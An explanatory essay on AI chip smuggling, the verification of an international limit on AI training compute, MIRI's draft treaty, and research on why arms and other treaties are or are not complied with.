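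Nobody can count successful smuggling directly. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, 2025) estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips reached China illegally in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. At roughly $30,000 each, that many chips would be worth about $4.2 billion, or 26 times the amount in the Texas case. The *Financial Times* reported in July 2025 that at least $1 billion worth of smuggled chips had reached China in three months.

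The Commerce Department had few people to enforce export controls. Grunewald and Fist found that it had one officer for all of South-East Asia and Australia. By comparison, the IAEA sends inspectors to some nuclear plants almost daily.

Large penalties may still fail to deter smugglers. The *Financial Times* found Chinese buyers paying about 50 per cent above the American price. A trader who buys chips for $100 million and sells them for $150 million gains $50 million. The Commerce Department can impose a civil fine of up to twice the value of the sale, or $300 million, so a 17 per cent chance of receiving the full fine would make smuggling unprofitable. But a small trading company is unlikely to have $300 million. Prison is a stronger deterrent, but only for people American police can arrest, which excludes buyers in China.

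The US government's interests have also conflicted. On the day prosecutors announced the Texas case, Trump said he would let Nvidia sell H200s to approved Chinese customers, with the government taking 25 per cent of the proceeds. Exporting them without a licence remained a crime. In November 2026 Bessent said the H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy under licence, but that Chinese companies had ordered few because China was trying to build its own chip industry. He thought that industry was probably many years behind. Trump argued that refusing to sell chips would lead China to make its own, although he said he would accept a complete ban.

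The original controls covered only chip sales, so Chinese companies could still rent computing power in data centres abroad. On 16 November 2026, three days before Trump met Xi, the Commerce Department introduced an interim rule that limits Chinese companies' remote access to AI chips and increases scrutiny of chip exports to several countries, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, although it belongs to the Commerce Department, whose secretary, Howard Lutnick, has favoured selling chips to China.

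Whether so much smuggling defeats the controls depends on where the chips end up. Colossus, one of the world's largest AI data centres, opened in 2024 with about 100,000 chips, so 140,000 smuggled chips in one place could have supported a leading developer. They would have been much less useful scattered among many buyers. The controls have probably made Chinese development slower and more expensive, but they have not given American officials a reliable count of the chips in China.

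### How inspectors could check a limit on training

A treaty limiting how much computing power anyone may use to train a model would need such a count. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describe how two rival governments could check each other's compliance. Both studies focus on large-scale development and assume that a well-funded state may try to cheat.

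Developers measure training by the number of arithmetic operations it takes. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. An H100 chip can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, and in practice training might use 40 per cent of that. Verification would involve five steps.

To count AI chips, inspectors would use manufacturers' records to trace each chip to its owner. At first, they could visit data centres and count the chips there. Later, chips could report their own location by replying to a network of servers. A reply that arrives within two milliseconds of a server's request must come from less than 300 kilometres away, because no signal travels faster than light. This method would reveal less than a visit, and it would work only if nobody could extract the secret key that identifies the chip.

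**2. Each country would declare its data centres** and the chips in them. Suppose manufacturers have made 2 million chips, countries declare 1.9 million, and inspectors confirm that 50,000 have been scrapped. The remaining 50,000 are missing. In 90 days, they could perform about 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations, more than seven times the estimate for training GPT-4. Chips are easier to account for than plutonium in a processing plant because they have serial numbers and can be counted without measurement error.

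**3. Inspect the sites.** Inspectors would check the declared numbers and install cameras to make sure no one removes chips. They could also limit the connections between groups of chips. Chips training a model together have to exchange huge amounts of data, while a model answering questions mainly sends out text. Scher and Thiergart suggest groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast links inside the group and very slow links to the outside. Such a group could serve customers but would contribute little to a large training run. They think this would require only minor changes to existing technology.

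**4. Inspectors check the reported work.** A data centre would keep a record of what its chips had done, and inspectors would confirm that the chip time left unaccounted for was too short for a forbidden training run. A centre with 10,000 chips has 21.6 million chip-hours in 90 days. If inspectors can account for 95 per cent of them, the remaining 1.08 million would allow about 1.6 × 10²⁴ operations. That is well below a limit of 10²⁶ but above a limit of 10²⁴, so lower limits require more precise accounting.

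Inspectors could check the record by repeating randomly chosen parts of the work and comparing the results. If a developer had falsified 10 per cent of the record, repeating 20 parts would catch at least one false entry 88 per cent of the time. If only 1 per cent were false, the chance would fall to 18 per cent. Inspectors would have to repeat the work on computers that both governments trust not to leak the developer's secrets or hide a violation, and no such facility exists. Power meters and devices that read the traffic between chips could provide a separate check.

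**5. Searching for undeclared activity.** Intelligence agencies could search for hidden sites, and inspectors could interview staff and protect whistleblowers. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes relatively simple and ready to use, but warn that their success depends on how many people know of a violation and how loyal they are. Staff at Biopreparat, the Soviet bioweapons programme, kept silent for years, which is a discouraging precedent.

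Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres, because developers may be able to spread one training run over many small sites. If fewer countries had large numbers of chips, fewer governments would have to take part. Trump's November promise to stop American companies from building data centres abroad could have that effect, although he made it for other reasons.

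| | Possible now | Needs development |
|---|---|---|
| **Counting chips** | Visits, cameras and sales records | Chips that securely report their location |
| **Limiting connections** | Probably, with minor changes and access to the site | Proof that a determined state cannot get around the limits |
| **Checking work** | Little that would stop a well-funded state | Trusted computers, traffic monitors, better power analysis |
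| **Finding hidden work** | Intelligence, interviews and whistleblowers | Better ways to judge how well these work |

Most of the technical methods would take years to develop. Scher and Thiergart expect that engineers could design and test one type of secure monitoring device in less than two years and then add it to existing chips. Baker and colleagues found plausible solutions to every technical problem they identified, but think a state could probably get around the technical checks until researchers make substantial progress. Their working paper has not gone through formal peer review, and nobody has tested the whole system against a government trying to cheat.

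Scher and Thiergart are more optimistic about a treaty needed soon, because inspectors with enough access could often do without advanced devices. But governments may refuse that access, as Moscow and later Washington did over biological weapons. Better devices would help most with this problem, because they could reduce how much an inspector has to see.

### MIRI's draft treaty

The strictest detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that believes superhuman AI would probably cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) calls for the United States and China to lead a coalition that stops the development of more capable AI until that development can continue safely. People could still use existing models.

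The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, about a twentieth of the estimated total for GPT-4, and monitor those above 10²². Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be in a registered, monitored facility. Sixteen H100s would take about 18 days to reach the monitoring threshold and five years to reach the banned level. The main danger from an unregistered group is therefore that someone could combine it with many others.

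MIRI's proposal would also forbid research that makes violations harder to detect or training more efficient, since more efficient training would let a developer build steadily more capable models while obeying the limit. Countries that broke the rules, or that stayed outside the agreement and tried to build superhuman AI, could face sanctions and, as a last resort, force against their AI facilities.

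This design lets others act before the training is finished, because a violator that succeeds could become too strong to punish. It also covers non-parties.

But the threat of force is much more believable against a small country than against China or the United States, which have the most advanced AI and could not attack each other's data centres without risking nuclear war. A government might also mistake permitted work for a violation, or claim to have found one as an excuse to attack. The ban on research would require governments to monitor what scientists study, which is more intrusive than counting chips and harder to do fairly. MIRI acknowledges that the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist. People who think extinction is likely may accept these drawbacks, but others would want stronger evidence of the danger before giving governments such powers.

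### How far chips resemble uranium

Supporters of a limit on AI training often compare AI chips with uranium. Both are physical, hard to make and necessary in large amounts for the most dangerous projects. The Dutch company ASML makes all the machines that print the finest chip patterns, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most advanced AI chips. Inspectors could therefore watch a few factories instead of searching the world. China's effort to build its own chip industry would add factories that inspectors could enter only with Beijing's permission.

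The comparison between enriching uranium and training an AI model is weakest once the uranium is enriched or the model is trained. A state with enriched uranium still has to build a bomb, and a second bomb needs more uranium. A trained model is a set of files that anyone with access can copy, and running it takes far fewer chips than training it. If inspectors miss one training run, they may therefore have to deal with many copies of the model. Removing the chips afterwards would not undo the training, but it would limit how many copies could run at once.

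A fixed limit on computing power also allows more capable models as methods improve. The IAEA, by contrast, can keep planning its inspections around 25 kg of uranium-235 because the physics of a bomb stays the same. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that better methods halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. If that continued, a training run of 10²⁴ operations two years from now would match one of 8 × 10²⁴ today, and four years from now it would match one of 64 × 10²⁴. A treaty would have to keep lowering its limit or suppress research into better methods, as MIRI proposes.

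AI has no equivalent of the physics of a nuclear bomb to show where the limit should be. Baker and colleagues point out that proving a model stayed below a limit does not prove it is safe. Inspectors can test for dangerous abilities, but Scher and Thiergart warn that the science of such testing is still young.

Commercial secrecy also makes AI harder to inspect than nuclear power. Nuclear inspectors mostly measure material, and a power station can let them count its fuel without revealing commercial secrets. AI inspectors would need to know what the chips were doing, which could expose code and models that companies have spent billions of dollars developing. This is why much of the work in both studies of verification is on devices that could confirm a claim without revealing the information behind it.

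The countries under inspection would also be different. Nuclear inspectors mostly visit states without nuclear weapons, but a limit on AI training would have to bind the United States and China first. The closer precedent is New START, which allowed the United States and Russia each to inspect the other's nuclear forces up to 18 times a year. Inspectors counted missiles and warheads but did not need to know how the other side designed its weapons.

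Chips have one advantage over nuclear material because they go out of date. Plutonium-239 takes about 24,000 years to lose half its radioactivity, while newer chips make an old one much less useful within several years. If manufacturers began registering every chip, the stock of untracked chips would gradually matter less. More efficient training methods would slow this by letting developers do more with old chips.

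## How design affects compliance

The agreements on weapons, ozone, industrial safety and AI differ in so many ways that no single case can show which feature made parties comply. To find out, researchers have compared large numbers of treaties, run experiments and studied why negotiators accepted or refused inspections.

### What 224 studies of treaties found

Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022) made the widest comparison, in *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*. They searched 24,096 records and found 224 studies that had measured a treaty's effects statistically. Only 82 of these gave enough detail to combine, and they covered 53 treaties.

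The studies measured different outcomes, from trade flows to child labour, so the team converted each result to a common score, the Z-statistic, which divides an estimated effect by its margin of uncertainty. The score shows how strong the evidence for an effect is, but a small effect measured with a lot of data can score as high as a large one measured with little.

Treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. Those on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, the sea and security had no measurable effect on average, and a few seemed to do harm. Outside trade and finance, the team compared treaties with and without procedures for complaints, oversight, transparency and enforcement. Only enforcement went with better results. Poirier and Hoffman, in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, a summary for policymakers, give financial sanctions and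 expulsion as examples. Trade treaties worked whether or not they had such penalties, Poirier said in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*

The review offers little evidence about weapons treaties. It covered only treaties with more than two parties, which excludes SALT II, New START and most other limits on the American and Soviet arsenals. If its 53 treaties were spread evenly over the six fields, about nine would be on security, and few arms treaties have enough members for a statistical study. A treaty can also succeed even when the average effect is near zero, and Fuhrmann and Lupu's results suggest that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did.

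Selection effects make the finding on enforcement less certain too. States that already intend to comply have little to fear from penalties and may accept them more readily, which would make penalties look more effective than they are. Penalties would look less effective than they are if negotiators added them mainly where they expected cheating. Some arms treaties may also have no effect despite good compliance, because agreements on conventional weapons often write the existing military balance into law, according to *Status Quo Constancy and Conventional Arms Control*.

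The reviewed studies found the largest effects when a treaty was signed, much smaller ones at ratification and none when it took legal force, Hoffman wrote in Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*. He infers that treaties work through the contacts and shared expectations that negotiations create. But governments may sign once they have already decided to change. Timing alone cannot show which explanation is right, just as it could not settle von Stein's dispute with Simmons and Hopkins over the payments rule.

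Poirier and Hoffman conclude that new treaties outside trade and finance are unlikely to be worth the effort without enforcement. But penalties may keep states from joining. Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues expected specific obligations, monitoring and enforcement to discourage membership, and financial or technical help to attract it. The ozone treaty encouraged countries to join by paying poorer members and restricting trade with non-members. There is less to offer a government in a weapons treaty if it wants the weapon.

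### Promises with and without penalties

Unlike historians, experimenters can assign penalties. In *Covenants with and without a Sword*, Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992) gave groups of eight students a problem like that of fishermen sharing a lake. In each round, every player divided 25 tokens between a safe investment and a shared resource. The resource paid well at first, but its returns fell as the group invested more. Each player could gain by investing more than was good for the group, but a group that invested too much lost most of the possible profit.

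Some groups could talk before playing, but they didn't have to do what they said. In others, a player could pay a fee to fine another player. The table shows the average share of the resource's maximum profit that groups earned.

| | Share of maximum profit | After fines and fees |
|---|---|---|
| **No talking, no fines** | 21% | |
| **One discussion** | 55% | |
| **Repeated discussions** | 73% | |
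| **Fines, no talking** | 37% | 9% |
| **One discussion, fines imposed by the experimenters** | 85% | 67% |
| **One discussion, fines chosen by the group** | 93% | 90% |

One discussion without penalties raised profits from 21 to 55 per cent of the maximum, although standard game theory predicts that such talk will change nothing. Talk alone can therefore affect behaviour, at least among people who can talk face to face and expect to play again.

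Players who could fine each other but not talk did worse, after paying for the fines, than players who had no fines. They had not agreed on what counted as overinvesting, and some of them fined others in revenge. Fines worked much better in groups that had agreed on a rule and chosen to enforce it.

Groups that talked but voted against fines earned 56 per cent, and their members broke the agreed plan 42 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent in groups that adopted fines. Some of this gap may be another selection effect, because groups that vote for fines may contain more people who mean to cooperate.

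Promises also weakened as the temptation to break them grew. Groups that could talk repeatedly earned nearly all of the possible profit when each player had 10 tokens, but less when each had 25. The stakes were a few dollars in either case, and no player could use one good round to dominate all the later ones, so the experiments are a better guide to fishing or pollution than to a race for a decisive weapon. Fieldwork on shared resources supports the experimental results. An earlier version of the paper, *Covenants With and Without a Sword*, points out that fishers, irrigators and herders have repeatedly organised themselves, watched one another and punished those who broke their commitments.

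### When companies follow their own rules

*Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) examines records from 1993 to 2003 on American factories subject to the Clean Air Act. Some of these factories had promised the Environmental Protection Agency that they would audit themselves and report their own violations.

Plants were more likely to keep their promises when regulators inspected them and their competitors heavily, and less likely when they had made the promises under an explicit threat of penalties. Short and Toffel suggest that threats weaken managers' own motives for obeying the rules. A simpler explanation is that managers who volunteered without a threat were more committed to begin with. In either case, a company that signs to end a threat aimed at it may do little afterwards.

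Plants with poor records, which most needed to improve, were the least likely to keep their promise to regulate themselves. Peers visited nuclear operators, and a strong regulator oversaw them. These conditions are closer to those under which Short and Toffel found that plants kept their promises.

### What an inspection gives away

Rival governments agree to inspection less often than its benefits might suggest. The usual explanation is fear of cheating, but Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, consider it incomplete because a government can remove that fear by letting inspectors look wherever they like.

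Inspectors, they argue, see more than the banned weapons. A visit that proves a base holds no missiles may also reveal where its defences are weak. An agreement must therefore reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the other side would rather exploit what it has learned than comply.

A simplified version of their model shows how these conditions can conflict. Suppose a government that arms in secret has a 20 per cent chance of finishing within a year. The new weapons would be worth 30 to it, compared with being caught, and the attempt costs 1. Keeping the agreement is worth 10. The government loses that 10 if it finishes, because the weapons then become obvious, or if inspectors catch it first. Let *p* be the chance that they detect an unfinished attempt. Cheating does not pay if

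10 × (0.2 + 0.8*p*) ≥ 0.2 × 30 − 1.

The right-hand side is 5, so *p* must be at least 38 per cent. If the weapons are worth 45, the minimum rises to 75 per cent. If any inspection able to detect more than 60 per cent of attempts would reveal enough to make an attack attractive, an agreement is possible when the minimum is 38 per cent but not when it is 75 per cent.

In the model, some agreement would always be possible if inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, however tempting it was to cheat. This assumes the other side would notice cheating at once and respond as effectively as it would have without an agreement. That assumption fails when governments relax after signing, as Western ones did about germ weapons.

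Coe and Vaynman test the idea on Iraq, the great powers between the world wars, and the Cold War. These arms races account for about 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. By 1996 Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes, yet it kept obstructing inspectors. It most wanted to protect Saddam Hussein's palaces and the offices of the security service that guarded him. That service had also hidden the weapons programmes, so inspectors had good reason to investigate it. But the United States was trying to help Iraqis overthrow Saddam, and the CIA had placed its own people in inspection teams. Recordings of Saddam's meetings show officials worrying that inspections would endanger the regime. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons.

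Iraq was still at fault, because it had deceived inspectors for years and planned to restart its weapons programmes after sanctions ended. It also had two reasons to refuse a visit, and outsiders could not tell which one applied at a given site.

A state may also want to hide weakness. In the early 1930s Britain resisted inspections of its forces partly because its stocks of war material had run dangerously low. If France had seen the "bareness of the cupboard", as the minister in charge of the navy put it, France would have doubted Britain's promise to help defend it against Germany.

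The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty avoided the problem by limiting inspections. In the early 1980s the United States had proposed inspections of any missile site at any time, but it then realised that it could not accept Soviet inspectors in its own factories on those terms. Negotiators settled on continuous monitoring of one missile factory in each country, with a sensor that could detect a banned missile leaving the gate without revealing the design of permitted ones. Each side knew the other could still hide some violations.

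Soviet politics also contributed. The inspections were milder than the earlier American proposal, but Soviet leaders' view of the danger had also changed. They had come to believe that their generals opposed inspections mainly to conceal waste and incompetence. This fits the argument of Vaynman's 2026 book that political upheaval inside a country can make arms control possible, as described in New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"*.

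Countries with few weapons have more to lose from openness. If inspections reveal where 20 missiles are, an attacker gains little against a country with 1,000 missiles but a great deal against a country with 30. Weisiger, in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, expects this problem to hinder agreements in South Asia and the Middle East.

### Technologies with military and civilian uses

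The conflict between proof and secrecy is worse for some technologies than for others. Almost all technology is dual-use, but this prevents only some agreements, and *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) attributes the difference to two features of the technology. The first is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use, which determines how closely inspectors have to look. The second is how far the technology is integrated into the rest of the armed forces and the economy, which determines how many other secrets inspectors would come across.

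The table applies their scheme to four technologies.

| | Few other secrets nearby | Many other secrets nearby |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Battleships: spies and newspapers were enough | Medium-range missiles: carefully limited inspections |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Uranium enrichment: close inspection of a few plants | Software for cyberattacks: neither side can safely allow enough inspection |

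Vaynman and Volpe describe a "dead zone" for cooperation, where a technology's military uses are hard to distinguish from its civilian ones and both sectors use it widely. Negotiators faced this problem long before software. In 1921, American officials gave up on limiting military aircraft because nobody could verifiably separate the civilian aircraft industry from the air force.

Limits on a technology can become easier to verify. Satellites made it possible to count missile silos from space in the 1970s, so the superpowers could limit them without inspections on the ground. Large AI training runs are probably now near the dead zone, where inspections thorough enough to detect cheating would reveal too many secrets, but devices that check chips without exposing code could move them away from it. The Center for a New American Security's *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* urges policymakers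 to influence how military AI develops, so that limits are easier to agree on later.

An outside monitor can also help by inspecting everything and reporting only whether a state has complied, but both sides have to trust the monitor. The CIA's use of the inspections in Iraq gives governments some reason to doubt that an international team will keep their secrets.

### Catching a violator in time

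Even where a state admits inspectors, they cannot be everywhere. Suppose a country declares 100 sites, one of which is being used to break the rules, and inspectors visit 10 at random each year. They have a 10 per cent chance of visiting that site in a given year, and a 41 per cent chance of visiting it at least once in five years (1 − 0.9⁵).

If inspectors never visited the same site twice, they would cover 50 sites in five years and the chance of detection would rise to 50 per cent. But a site could then cheat after its visit without risking another, so random return visits are usually worth the lower chance of detection. Inspectors may also miss breaches at the sites they visit. If they notice only half of them, the chance of detection over five years of random visits falls to 23 per cent.

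Inspectors who visit only declared sites have no chance of catching a violation at an undeclared one, however many visits they make. More routine visits would not have exposed the workshops that Iraq left out of its nuclear declaration. Such visits may even push a violator towards secret sites, which inspectors can find only through tips, intelligence or a right to go anywhere.

Whether 41 per cent is good enough depends on how long the violator needs. The table gives the chance that inspectors reach the guilty site early enough for other governments to respond, assuming a response takes a year from the discovery of a breach.

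| Time the violator needs for a lasting advantage | 10 visits a year | 50 visits a year |
|---|---|---|
| **1 year** | 0% | 0% |
| **2 years** | 10% | 50% |
| **5 years** | 34% | 94% |
| **10 years** | 61% | Over 99% |

If a violator needs only a year to succeed, extra inspections achieve nothing. The agreement then has to slow the violator down, as the 2015 Iran deal tried to do, or speed up the response. Battleships were easy to control partly because they took years to build. Coe and Vaynman quote a British naval assessment that, even without inspections, "large excess would be readily detected."

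Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the United States missed small excesses in ship weight, which were harder for spies to detect than extra battleships under construction. But countries complied with the treaty's most important limit, the number of large ships.

### Who punishes, and whether they want to

Once a violation is discovered, governments still have to act on it. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, argues that Washington usually avoids confronting violators because it wants to protect the negotiating process, and that it keeps observing agreements long after its opponents have stopped. That does not fully explain why Washington protested quietly over the Soviet germ weapons programme, because it also wanted Moscow's help with German reunification.

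When a country leaves a treaty because it believes another has broken it, the withdrawal can also free the accused country from the treaty's limits, as happened with the INF Treaty. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a banned missile, which Russia denied. Five years of complaints and some sanctions on Russian companies followed, while Russia put the missile into service. The United States withdrew in 2019, and left the Open Skies Treaty on surveillance flights the next year, according to HCSS (2024), a Dutch research institute.

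A threat to end an agreement over a minor breach is unconvincing. Suppose a violation makes the violator's rival lose 2 units, and the rival would lose 10 if the agreement collapsed. The violator can keep violating, knowing that its rival would rather put up with it. A threat to impose a smaller penalty, from which the rival would lose 1 and the violator 3, is easier to believe. It deters the violation if the violator would gain less than 3 and expects to be caught. A small first penalty also does less damage if the accusation turns out to be false.

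The United States tried this approach with New START, the 2010 treaty with Russia that limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic, and Russia refused to resume them in 2022. In February 2023, during its war in Ukraine, Russia suspended its participation, although the treaty had no provision for doing so. The United States called the suspension legally invalid and responded in steps, withholding its twice-yearly data and then its notices of missile movements, and revoking Russian inspectors' visas. It said it would reverse these measures if Russia resumed participation.

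Russia did not return, but it said it would keep to the limits. In January 2025, the State Department judged that Russia might have slightly exceeded the warhead limit during parts of 2024 but had not done so on a large scale. Russia's interest in avoiding a costly build-up probably restrained it more than the loss of American data did.

Gradual penalties suit violations that build up slowly, but they are dangerous against a violator that needs to succeed only once, because it may do so before the penalties become serious. In such cases, a government has to decide on a strong response beforehand and convince others that it will carry it out.

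### Leaving without breaking the rules

A government that dislikes an agreement may be able to withdraw legally instead of cheating. The Washington Naval Treaty allowed Japan 315,000 tons of battleships and battlecruisers, compared with 525,000 each for Britain and the United States. Japanese naval officers resented the ratio. Any party could end the treaty by giving two years' notice, but it could not end before the end of 1936. Japan gave notice in December 1934, and the treaty ended for all parties at the end of 1936.

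The notice gave Japan's rivals time to prepare. In October 1937 the United States began building its first new battleship since the treaty, about a week before Japan started on the *Yamato*. The Japanese ship was nearly twice the old limit of 35,000 tons, and Japan hid this so well that American intelligence underestimated its size for years. The British were therefore too confident that any large excess would come to light, since a determined government could conceal one.

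New START ended without either party giving notice of withdrawal. Its ten-year term could be extended once, by up to five years, and the United States and Russia used that extension in 2021. In September 2025 President Putin offered to keep to the treaty's limits for another year if the United States did the same, but the two countries had signed no replacement. When the treaty expired on 5 February 2026, no treaty limited the two largest nuclear arsenals for the first time in more than half a century.

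Parties can be serious about an agreement that has a fixed end date. Koremenos (2019), in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment*, rejects the idea that longer-lasting agreements are more serious. Governments that cannot predict how weapons or rivals will change may accept strict limits for ten years but not permanent ones. In that case, removing the end date would weaken the treaty or reduce its membership.

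The length of notice a state must give before leaving a treaty matters more than its right to leave. A notice period protects the other parties only if it gives them time to respond before the departing state gains a lasting advantage. The Washington Naval Treaty's two years was long enough because battleships took about four years to build. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's three months may be too short when a state already has highly enriched uranium.
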